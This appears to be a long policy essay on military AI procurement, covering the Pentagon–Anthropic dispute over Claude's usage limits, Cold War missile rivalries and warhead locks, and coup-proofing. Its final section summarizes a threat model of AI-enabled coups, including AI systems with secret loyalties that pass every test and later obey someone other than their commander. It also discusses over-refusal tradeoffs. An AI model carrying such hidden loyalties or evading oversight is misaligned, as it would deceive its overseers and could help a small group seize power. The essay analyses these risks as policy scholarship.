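*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several later models, which support some of these findings and qualify the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which fits the older result. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not at all if it is high. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for them to keep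 to a slower pace, probably because a firm will hold back for long only if it can see its rival doing the same. This is nearly the opposite of the older finding about information.

A laboratory game offers some support for the racing argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward but built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The rival's behavior, the fear of falling behind and participants' own attitudes to risk all contributed to unsafe choices.

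### What a buyer can change

A government that buys from several suppliers sets the terms of the prize, whereas in the racing model a fixed rule gives the whole prize to the first team to finish. The government can test each supplier's AI system before it pays, or choose a slower supplier because its system is safer.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) shows how much inspection can matter, using a model in which two developers share a benefit in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays an extra cost and moves more slowly, but it takes the whole benefit if an unsafe competitor is found out.

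Suppose the benefit is $100 million, safety costs $10 million, and an unsafe developer works three times as fast. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns $40 million (half the benefit, minus the cost), while an unsafe one earns $75 million if nobody inspects. If the buyer catches unsafe work half the time, the unsafe developer's average falls to $37.5 million, so the buyer can make safety more profitable without reducing the number of developers.

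*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also uses the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and changes the prize by having firms promise to share very large profits. A military buyer can change the prize more directly, but it has to want safety. In the W88 competition, the military rewarded small size and received a small warhead.

The racing model is too optimistic in assuming that a disaster hurts the winning team as much as anyone else. If a supplier's AI system labels a school bus as a tank, the people on the bus suffer far more than the supplier does. The supplier therefore has less reason to be careful than a team in the racing model, unless the buyer or the law penalizes it for such errors.

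Competition can weaken conditions of use, because the buyer may regard a limit as a defect. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to the Department without limits and $80 million with one. With no alternative, the Department does best to accept the limit. If a rival offers a model without limits worth $90 million, the first supplier must drop its limit or lose the sale. But if the rival's model is worth only $70 million, the first supplier can keep its limit. The quality of the next-best model therefore matters more than the number of suppliers. If the law imposed the same limit on every supplier, none could win business by dropping it.

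### The dispute over Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

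In fall 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. GAO noted that the strategy also changed the Department's definition of responsible AI, which now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

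Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

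Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal decision followed on March 3. On March 4, however, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close."

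Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping its limits were partly technical. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. The company argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

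The Department's main stated reason was control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. In a four-page memo, Michael argued that the company could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the point about approval referred to a December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had allegedly said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

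If that account is right, the Department had a reasonable practical objection, since a commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The fear that Anthropic would interfere with a running model has less support. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic also cannot see what the Department asks Claude to do.

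### Two courts, two answers

The Department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company went to two courts on March 9. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic provisionally on March 26 and on nearly all its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond first. The label also did not fit the law it was based on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. It was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and Lin found those talks hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

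The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on April 8 to suspend the Department's decision. On September 25 it upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the Department from doing authorized work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

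One judge may have been thinking of the model already in use, and the other of its replacement. Anthropic cannot change a model that is already on the Department's network, but it trains the next one, and a company could build its values into that version. But Lin observed that the Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a problem.

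Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors." The court had not yet ruled on the request by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

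Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would not have to accept the two limits. Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier, and nobody in the case disputed this. The courts are deciding what further action the Department may take against a company whose terms it rejects. That matters for competition because a supplier may still insist on a limit if it risks losing one contract, but probably not if it risks losing every customer with military business.

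### From one supplier to eight

On May 1, 2026, the Department announced agreements to put more companies' technology on its classified networks. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 networks, which handle more sensitive material.

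Kane and Chaudhry counted only one supplier on the most highly classified networks before May. The Department had some alternatives even then, since OpenAI and SpaceX had already supplied tools for military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The count of eight companies overstates the choice of models, because several of them are better known for chips or cloud computing, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

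Still, the military had depended on Claude. Central Command used it through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because another company might take the lead in any month. By then about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and the Maven work had moved months earlier, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On August 31 the Department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

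The move took more than six months, even with the secretary pressing for it. Other suppliers were therefore a backup in case of a long dispute or a company falling behind. They would have helped much less if Claude had failed during a battle, unless someone had already connected their models to the same software.

### More freedom for elected leaders, or less caution

Defenders of the Department see the change as a gain for civilian control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company can refuse the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong leads to the same conclusion. If elected leaders may make lawful mistakes,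 a supplier should not be able to stop them just because it has the only available model.

This argument seems strong as a case for having several suppliers, but weaker as a case for refusing every limit. The Department routinely accepts conditions in contracts, and it could have kept Anthropic for permitted work while using another model for the rest. The argument also leaves out Congress, which is part of elected government too. Its members cannot judge whether "all lawful uses" is acceptable for a particular system if they do not know what the system does or what its contract allows.

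Critics worry that a buyer with many suppliers can pass over whichever one sets the strictest terms. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows that officials used this possibility in bargaining. Suppliers would then learn to keep their doubts to themselves, including those based on knowing how their models fail. The company that builds a model may be the first to know that it behaves erratically when it controls a weapon, so the military would lose a source of warnings as well as a contractual limit.

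However, the dispute is weak evidence of a race among suppliers. The Department demanded the same language in every contract, and it might well have demanded it from a single supplier too. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act did not depend on having other suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, but the record does not show whether it did so because of its competitors, because it wanted to help the military, or because the restrictions did not suit military work. It kept the two limits it cared about most despite the competition, and lost the business.

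A market could lower safety terms without any company changing its own. Suppose one of four suppliers insists on a limit and the buyer stops buying from it. The other three have the same terms as before, but nothing the buyer uses has the limit any more. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race lowers safety because teams cut their own precautions. Here the limits were removed mainly by the buyer's choice, so the buyer could restore them by asking for them, and Congress could require it to.

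### What the other suppliers agreed to

Comparing the terms would show whether the other suppliers really accepted fewer limits, but most of the documents remain secret. The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reported in September that the government had so far released only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's.

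| Supplier | What is public about limits on military use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two prohibited uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | One contract for classified networks, with a disputed clause about refusals |
| Google and xAI | Redacted prototype contracts from 2025, but no contracts for classified networks as of September 2026 |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | No meaningful information on limits as of July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren |

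Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so the suppliers that followed Anthropic have probably accepted it. Their terms could still differ, because a contract that allows any lawful use could also require a person to approve certain actions or leave the supplier in charge of some technical safeguard. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Department, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. But he was criticizing a competitor hours after losing the Department's business, so the message is poor evidence of how well the layer works.

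The disputed clause in the OpenAI document asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A model refuses when it declines a request, often because its developer trained it to avoid that kind of task. OpenAI and the Department both deny agreeing to the clause. *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that OpenAI called the document an early draft and said it had rejected the wording and the Department had agreed to delete it. The article also reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

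If OpenAI's account is accurate, a supplier can refuse at least some of the Department's wording and keep its contract. That would be evidence against the claim that competition forces companies to accept whatever the buyer proposes. If the lawyer's first answer was accurate, the Department obtained a promise about the model's behavior that goes well beyond permission to use it. The public cannot yet tell which account is right, and Congress would have to ask for the final contract to find out.

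### Contract terms and technical safety

Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Department used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation from a leak, a contractor or a lawsuit, if at all. The limits were therefore weaker protection for civilians than the public argument suggested. "Veto" is also a rather strong word for them, because a commander who broke the contract would still have had a working model. The limits might have influenced the Department's lawyers and planners, but the record includes no measurement of that.

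Lin described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, software watches for harmful activity and can sometimes step in, and a usage policy tells customers what they may do. In the special version for national security, the monitoring software recorded risk scores but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The dispute was mostly about the usage policy. The strictness of a supplier's terms does not determine how reliable its model is, so a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" could still deliver a carefully trained model.

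The clause about refusals would affect the model itself, and reducing refusals can help or harm. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which needs to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this. People can also die when a military model refuses a proper request.

Suppose a headquarters makes 1,000 requests, of which 990 are proper and 10 would lead to an unlawful strike if the model complied. One model refuses 2 percent of the proper requests and 80 percent of the improper ones, so it wrongly refuses about 20 requests and complies with two improper ones. Another model, tuned to refuse as little as possible, refuses 0.2 percent of the proper requests and 20 percent of the improper ones, so it wrongly refuses only about two requests but complies with eight improper ones.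 A contract that mentions only the total number of refusals would favor the second model.

Nobody outside the government and its suppliers can say where the models fall on this scale. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, but that concerned security against sabotage and reveals little about how often any of them misreads an image or a command. Michael reported that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but neither preference nor speed measures accuracy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Department has added suppliers faster than it has added staff to evaluate them. If the Department ran Claude and its replacements on the same requests and published how often each refused a proper request or carried out an improper one, Congress could see whether changing suppliers had made the military's AI safer,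 even if the contracts stayed secret.

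## Whether divided forces are easier for civilians to control: missiles, warhead locks and coups

Supporters of rivalry between armed services often think of the 1950s, when the US Army, Navy and Air Force each backed a different missile and publicly criticized the others' missiles. Civilians learned a lot from these quarrels but found it harder to act on what they learned, and the obstacles differed from case to case.

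### Thor and Jupiter

In 1955 the Army proposed a ballistic missile called Jupiter and the Air Force proposed one called Thor (Armacost 1999, *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy*). Each would carry a nuclear warhead about 1,500 miles, enough to reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved both.

There was a technical case for two programs because the United States had never built such a missile and officials feared that the Soviet Union would have one first. Nelson recommended parallel development under roughly these conditions. But the services also had their own reasons. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear bombers to hold down military spending. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013) reports that between 1954 and 1960 the Air Force's share of the budget rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell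 from 65 to 51 percent. The Army wanted a part in the main mission of the time, and it could describe a ballistic missile as very long-range artillery.

In the 1940s, a joint committee had the chance to settle which service should build which missiles. The committee, which included Army and Navy representatives, avoided controversy and resisted attempts to divide missile projects among the services, according to an official U.S. Department of Defense history.

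In November 1956 Wilson gave the Air Force control of all land-based missiles of this range, including Jupiter. The Navy, until then a partner in Jupiter, left to build its own missile. According to the Jupiter program's *History*, the Army was "developing a missile that it could not employ," and nobody was sure the Air Force wanted it. Wilson let the work continue.

The 1957 flight tests gave civilians the kind of information that supporters of rivalry hope for. The first four Thors failed, while a Jupiter flew its full distance on the third attempt, on May 31. That summer, Time called Thor "bug-ridden" and reported that the Army was making its boldest bid yet for operational control of such missiles. If Thor had been the only program, officials might have blamed its failures on the difficulty of the task, but Jupiter's flight made that excuse less convincing.

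*U.S. Missile Programme*, a newspaper report of October 1957, quotes a response from the Air Force Association, which called reports of the Army's successes "a mishmash of half-truths, outright fabrications and deliberately misleading implications." (The same group, under a newer name, objected to the Autonomous Warfare Command in 2026.) The association also mocked the Army's missiles as hand-made and hand-fired. The language was partisan, but the point was reasonable. Success with a few missiles that engineers carefully built and launched does not prove that a factory can produce dozens of them or that ordinary crews can fire them.

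Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* went further and denied that Thor and Jupiter were competing approaches to the same weapon. If Wilson had accepted that, the test results would have mattered little in choosing which missile to keep. Part of the Army's case became public through a leak. Colonel John Nickerson, who worked on Jupiter, circulated a paper attacking Wilson's decision, and a court-martial convicted him of security violations.

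In August 1957 Wilson told a three-man committee to merge the two missiles into one, Time reported. One member, Major General John Medaris, ran the Army's missile arsenal, and another, Major General Bernard Schriever, ran the Air Force's missile program, so neither was likely to give up his own design. The third, Wilson's assistant William Holaday, had to judge between two experts with opposite interests.

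The committee had not settled the matter when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on October 4. After that, canceling any missile was politically dangerous, and Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, ordered both into production. The *History* argues that it would have been unwise to drop Jupiter, which flight tests had proven, for a program of "only promise." That is the Army's view, and it slightly understates the progress of Thor, which had made its first successful flight two weeks before Sputnik.

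The United States eventually put 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. It had removed them all by 1963, partly because longer-range missiles had made them unnecessary and partly, in Turkey's case, to settle the Cuban missile crisis. Jupiter's engine came from the company Rocketdyne, as Trefz notes in *Book Review*, a discussion of Armacost's 1969 book on the controversy. Thor used a close relative of that engine, so the two programs offered less protection against a shared fault than one might expect.

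Civilians therefore learned which missile was flying better but never made the choice this information was meant to inform. The rivalry was more useful in the design of components. The Army covered its nose cone with a material that burned away slowly and carried off heat as the warhead fell back through the atmosphere, whereas Thor used a heavy piece of copper to absorb the heat. The Army recovered a test nose cone in August 1957, and the Air Force later used the same principle on its own missiles, which did not require anyone to decide which service would lose its program.

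### Polaris and a different strategy

After leaving the Jupiter program, the Navy built Polaris, a missile that submarines could carry. Its early W47 warheads had the safety device that jammed. Polaris gave civilians a different strategy as well as a different missile.

Eisenhower's policy was to threaten massive nuclear retaliation, mainly with Air Force bombers. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, proposed "finite deterrence" instead. The United States would keep only as many warheads as it needed to strike back after an attack and put them on submarines the Soviet Union could not find. Navy leaders argued that land-based weapons were dangerous because a president who expected to lose them in a surprise attack would be tempted to fire first. Bombers on constant alert also made an accident more likely.

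The Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, opposed any kind of limited nuclear attack until 1960. With Polaris threatening its mission, the Air Force began to promote a plan to strike Soviet military forces first and spare the cities, which required accuracy and power that submarine missiles lacked. The Army was arguing for larger conventional forces. A president who disliked massive retaliation now had several detailed alternatives. Friedman and colleagues credit this to interservice rivalry, which Eisenhower said he hated.

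But the Navy did not take its argument to its conclusion. Vice Admiral Ruthven Libby wrote to Burke that the seaborne force should largely replace SAC's, and Budget Director Maurice Stans asked why Polaris should not take over the Air Force's nuclear role. Burke declined, saying, "We do not propose to take over someone else's function." This remark fits Sapolsky's comparison of the services to a cartel. Burke probably knew more than any civilian about why submarines might make other missiles unnecessary, but he chose not to ask for their removal. Eisenhower worried about redundancy in the arsenal but never argued for removing those missiles either.

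The United States ended up with three kinds of nuclear forces: bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. In the 1960s the Navy and Air Force stopped criticizing each other's nuclear weapons and began to argue that all three were necessary. Friedman and colleagues think this kept civilians from seeing the flaws in that argument. They wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and wanted an arsenal based only on submarines, so they had a reason to regret that the criticism stopped. A defender of the three-part force could answer that the agreement was sensible. Civilians could not easily tell whether the services had agreed on the merits or for convenience, because nobody with the necessary expertise was still arguing the other side.

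Estimates of Soviet strength show more clearly what rival services can contribute. The Air Force predicted a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. In June 1961 it thought the Soviets had at least 120 launchers for long-range missiles, while Army and Navy intelligence thought there were only a few. By September, satellite photographs had lowered the official estimate to between 10 and 25. The Army and Navy had been much closer to that figure than the Air Force, even though fear of the gap had helped the Navy get money for Polaris.

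Yet a president could not tell from the disagreement whom to believe. Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap because secret U-2 flights had found few deployed missiles, but he could not say so publicly without revealing the flights. Photographs independent of both sides settled the question. Similarly, a secretary of defense who hears two services disagree about a target-recognition system needs test images that neither service has chosen.

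### Two Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because it had no Congress to lobby and no free press to receive leaks. Its missile design bureaus, large engineering organizations that competed with each other, mostly served the same customer, the Strategic Rocket Forces. In the late 1960s Mikhail Yangel's bureau in Ukraine and Vladimir Chelomei's near Moscow each proposed a replacement for an earlier light intercontinental missile. The quarrel became so bitter that participants later called it the "little civil war."

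They disagreed about strategy too. Yangel wanted missiles in heavily protected silos that could survive an American attack and then retaliate. Chelomei cared less about hard silos and more about deploying missiles cheaply and in large numbers. Leonid Brezhnev and the other leaders could not settle this just by comparing flight tests, because which missile was better depended on what kind of war they expected.

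Each designer also had a patron. Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the arms industry, favored Yangel, and the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, favored Chelomei. Chelomei had done well under Nikita Khrushchev, whose son worked at his design bureau. At a meeting in Crimea in 1969, the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, who led an expert commission on the dispute, supported a strategy of retaliation and protected silos. The leadership moved toward Yangel's strategy but let both bureaus build their missiles. Yangel died in 1971, and from 1975 the Soviet Union deployed both designs, which NATO called the SS-17 and the SS-19.

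The Soviet leaders benefited from a clear argument about what their missiles were for. They acted on part of it, but not the part that would have taken a program away from a powerful official. The American outcome was similar, which suggests that members of Congress protecting jobs were not the whole explanation for Thor and Jupiter. Choosing between two designs also meant choosing between colleagues, and a leader could avoid that by paying for both. These are only two cases, though, and other competitions in both countries ended with a single winner.

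Both pairs of missiles also entered service when leaders felt they were behind or barely level in an arms race. The Department's AI leaders describe their situation similarly. The conditions that make a government most likely to start two programs may also make it hardest to close the weaker one.

### Locks on nuclear warheads

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a permissive action link (PAL) as a coded lock that prevents a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. PALs test whether civilians can impose a safety rule that separate forces do not want, which is different from testing whether civilians can use information to choose between weapons.

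The idea of putting locks on nuclear warheads came from outside the armed services. In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Agnew and engineers at Sandia promoted a lock that would keep an ally, a thief or a rogue officer from using such a bomb. It was first called a "prescribed action link," but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive," which sounded less restrictive, hoping to appease the military.

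The Joint Chiefs were unenthusiastic about warhead locks. "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," they argued, and they cared more about readiness. They had a point, since a lock that helps prevent wrongful action also makes failure to act more likely. But the president was entitled to decide which error was worse.

After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy halted the spread of nuclear weapons among the NATO allies. Papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* show that a presidential memorandum of June 1962 dealt with locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, and that the lock project received the highest national priority in March 1963. The halt probably mattered as much as the memorandum, because commanders wanted the weapons in Europe and Kennedy could withhold them until the commanders accepted the locks.

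The Air Force next fitted a similar control to Minuteman, its main land-based missile, so that a launch crew needed a code from outside the silo. Accounts differ on whether it did so under outside pressure. Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, an essay from a submariners' association, says it did not, although its author learned the reasons for the decision only years later. That account is hard to reconcile with another paper in the Document Library, a presidential memorandum of August 1963 called "Permissive Link for Minuteman," since the White House was evidently interested in the control, whatever SAC thought.

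A lock is also of little use if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the codes to eight zeros and kept them there until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, presidents relied for years on a safeguard that the Air Force had quietly disabled, which is a clear case of what Feaver calls shirking. Because the two accounts conflict, outsiders still cannot tell whether the rule had any effect.

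The Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable control for 35 years after the first memorandum. The Navy argued mainly that a submerged submarine is hard to reach, and that a crew that lost contact with a destroyed Washington could never receive a code. Holland (1988), a retired rear admiral, stressed that submarine crews, like every other force, could use their weapons only on a positive command from the president or a lawful successor. Several officers also had to agree that the order was genuine, and many of the crew had to cooperate in a launch. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) treats such procedures as safeguards alongside the locks and other devices.

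Holland's premise weakens the Navy's objection, though. If a crew may fire only after receiving an order, the order can include the code, and the lock blocks only launches that the rules already forbid. The lock would still carry risks, because part of the message might arrive garbled, and an enemy might be less afraid of submarines that could not fire once Washington was destroyed.

In the late 1970s, according to the Naval Submarine League, advocates of land-based missiles were the first to raise the danger of an unauthorized launch from a submarine. Academics took it up afterward. The advocates had an obvious motive, since they were competing with submarines for money, but the question was a good one, and the Navy had little reason to raise it. This is perhaps the best example in the nuclear record of a rival drawing attention to a gap in control.

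The warning took a long time to have any effect. In 1992 an official commission recommended a device that would make a submarine crew depend on a message from outside, and the Navy finished installing it in 1997. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the loss of readiness must have seemed easier to accept.

Presidents got every force to accept that only they could order a launch. They had much more trouble getting each force to install a physical barrier, even for weapons that could each destroy a city. Some of the delay was justified, because submarines differ technically from silos. But an exception based on a real technical difference can last for decades if the service that benefits from it is also the main source of advice on whether it is still needed.

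### Guards, militias and coups

The Navy and Air Force competed for budgets and never considered overthrowing the government. In many countries, though, rulers fear coups and divide their forces to guard against them, a practice called counterbalancing. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin of Hamilton College.

De Bruin (2021) compiled a dataset on how 375 security forces in 110 countries were commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed from 1960 to 2010. The dataset draws on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, coup participants' memoirs and news reports (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). A force counts as a potential counterweight if it is outside the regular military's command and could obstruct a coup. Typical examples are presidential guards, militarized police and militias.

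Earlier research mostly looked at rulers who had divided their forces and survived, so it could not show whether the division saved them. De Bruin corrected this weakness by comparing failures with successes, and added case studies of sixteen coup attempts, four of which succeeded.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights, but that counterweights do not make attempts less common. Creating a new counterweight is associated with a higher risk of an attempt in the following year, presumably because officers resent losing money and status to it.

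An example with invented numbers shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical average. A new counterweight raises the chance of an attempt to 7 percent in its first year and cuts the success rate to 35 percent.

| Situation | Chance of an attempt in a year | Share that succeed | Chance of a successful coup |
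|---|---|---|---|
| No counterweight | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| First year of a counterweight | 7% | 35% | 2.45% |
| Later years | 4% | 35% | 1.4% |

The ruler is worse off in the first year but better off afterward if the regime survives. Failed coup attempts, which are more than twice as common in the first year, also do damage because rulers often use them to justify purges and repression.

De Bruin cannot rule out that the extra attempts might have happened anyway, as noted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book. Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to create a new force, and they may be right to fear one. The type of force seems to matter too. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant link with them. Individual cases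 do not always follow the average. For example, Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard, and soldiers overthrew him in 1966.

Gutmann, a University of Hamburg researcher who has also studied the question, remained "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and asked whether the results on coup success would hold under other measures. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that timing is essential and examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the military may retaliate.

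Dividing forces has two further drawbacks. When a country has an armed counterweight, a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war, because a second force is able to fight. In 1963 the Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup, but an attempt two years later led to war. Armies that rulers have organized to prevent coups also often fight badly, as Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army*. Forbidding units to train together or share information makes it harder for them to plot a coup, but also harder to coordinate an attack on an enemy.

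These results do not transfer easily to the Pentagon. De Bruin studied countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and told Hamilton College, in *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that nobody was expected to find the book relevant to America. The book also leaves out "self-coups," in which a leader in office seizes more power than the law allows. A presidential guard may protect a president from the army without doing anything to prevent a self-coup.

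The explanation for why divided forces stop coups may transfer to military AI programs. In the case studies, these forces seem to stop coups more by resisting them than by preventing plotters from coordinating. Some members of a counterweight force fight back because they expect a new regime to disband them or cut their privileges. This depends on the forces being made up of people with something to lose.

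### Coups with machines instead of soldiers

A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what happens when those people are no longer necessary. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group might carry out a coup without them, even in an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discussed this at length in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

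The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A company's leaders could build secret loyalties into its AI, so that military robots pass every test but later obey someone other than their commander. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

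Davidson and colleagues favor dividing the development and control of military AI. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough AI-enabled forces to stage a coup. They say developers should share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access, and governments should avoid centralizing frontier AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The paper also recommends rules against helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties and stronger oversight by legislatures.

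Having several suppliers helps most against secret loyalties. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1 percent chance of having planted one. With a single supplier, there is a 1 percent chance that every military drone is compromised. With four suppliers that each provide a quarter of the drones, the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal rises to nearly 4 percent, but the chance that most of the drones are compromised falls to about four in a million. De Bruin's result follows the same pattern, with more chances of an attempt but less chance of success. However, if all four suppliers adapted the same base model, one loyalty planted in that model could compromise every drone. Even a quarter of the drones might be enough for a coup, since coups often begin with a small part of the army.

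The Department's move to eight suppliers partly does what the paper recommends, although its stated aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock," according to Fudan University. Having several suppliers can also make it harder to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* raises this problem for smaller countries that buy from abroad.

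But having more suppliers does not prevent open loyalty to a leader, because eight companies can deliver eight models that all obey the same official. The rule that no single person should direct too much of the force is meant to cover this, but it is hard to apply to a president, who lawfully commands all of it. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the paper, imagined a more cynical outcome, in which leaders guard against coups by installing their own allies to supervise the AI companies. The reader did not endorse this prediction, but rulers who created presidential guards did much the same thing.

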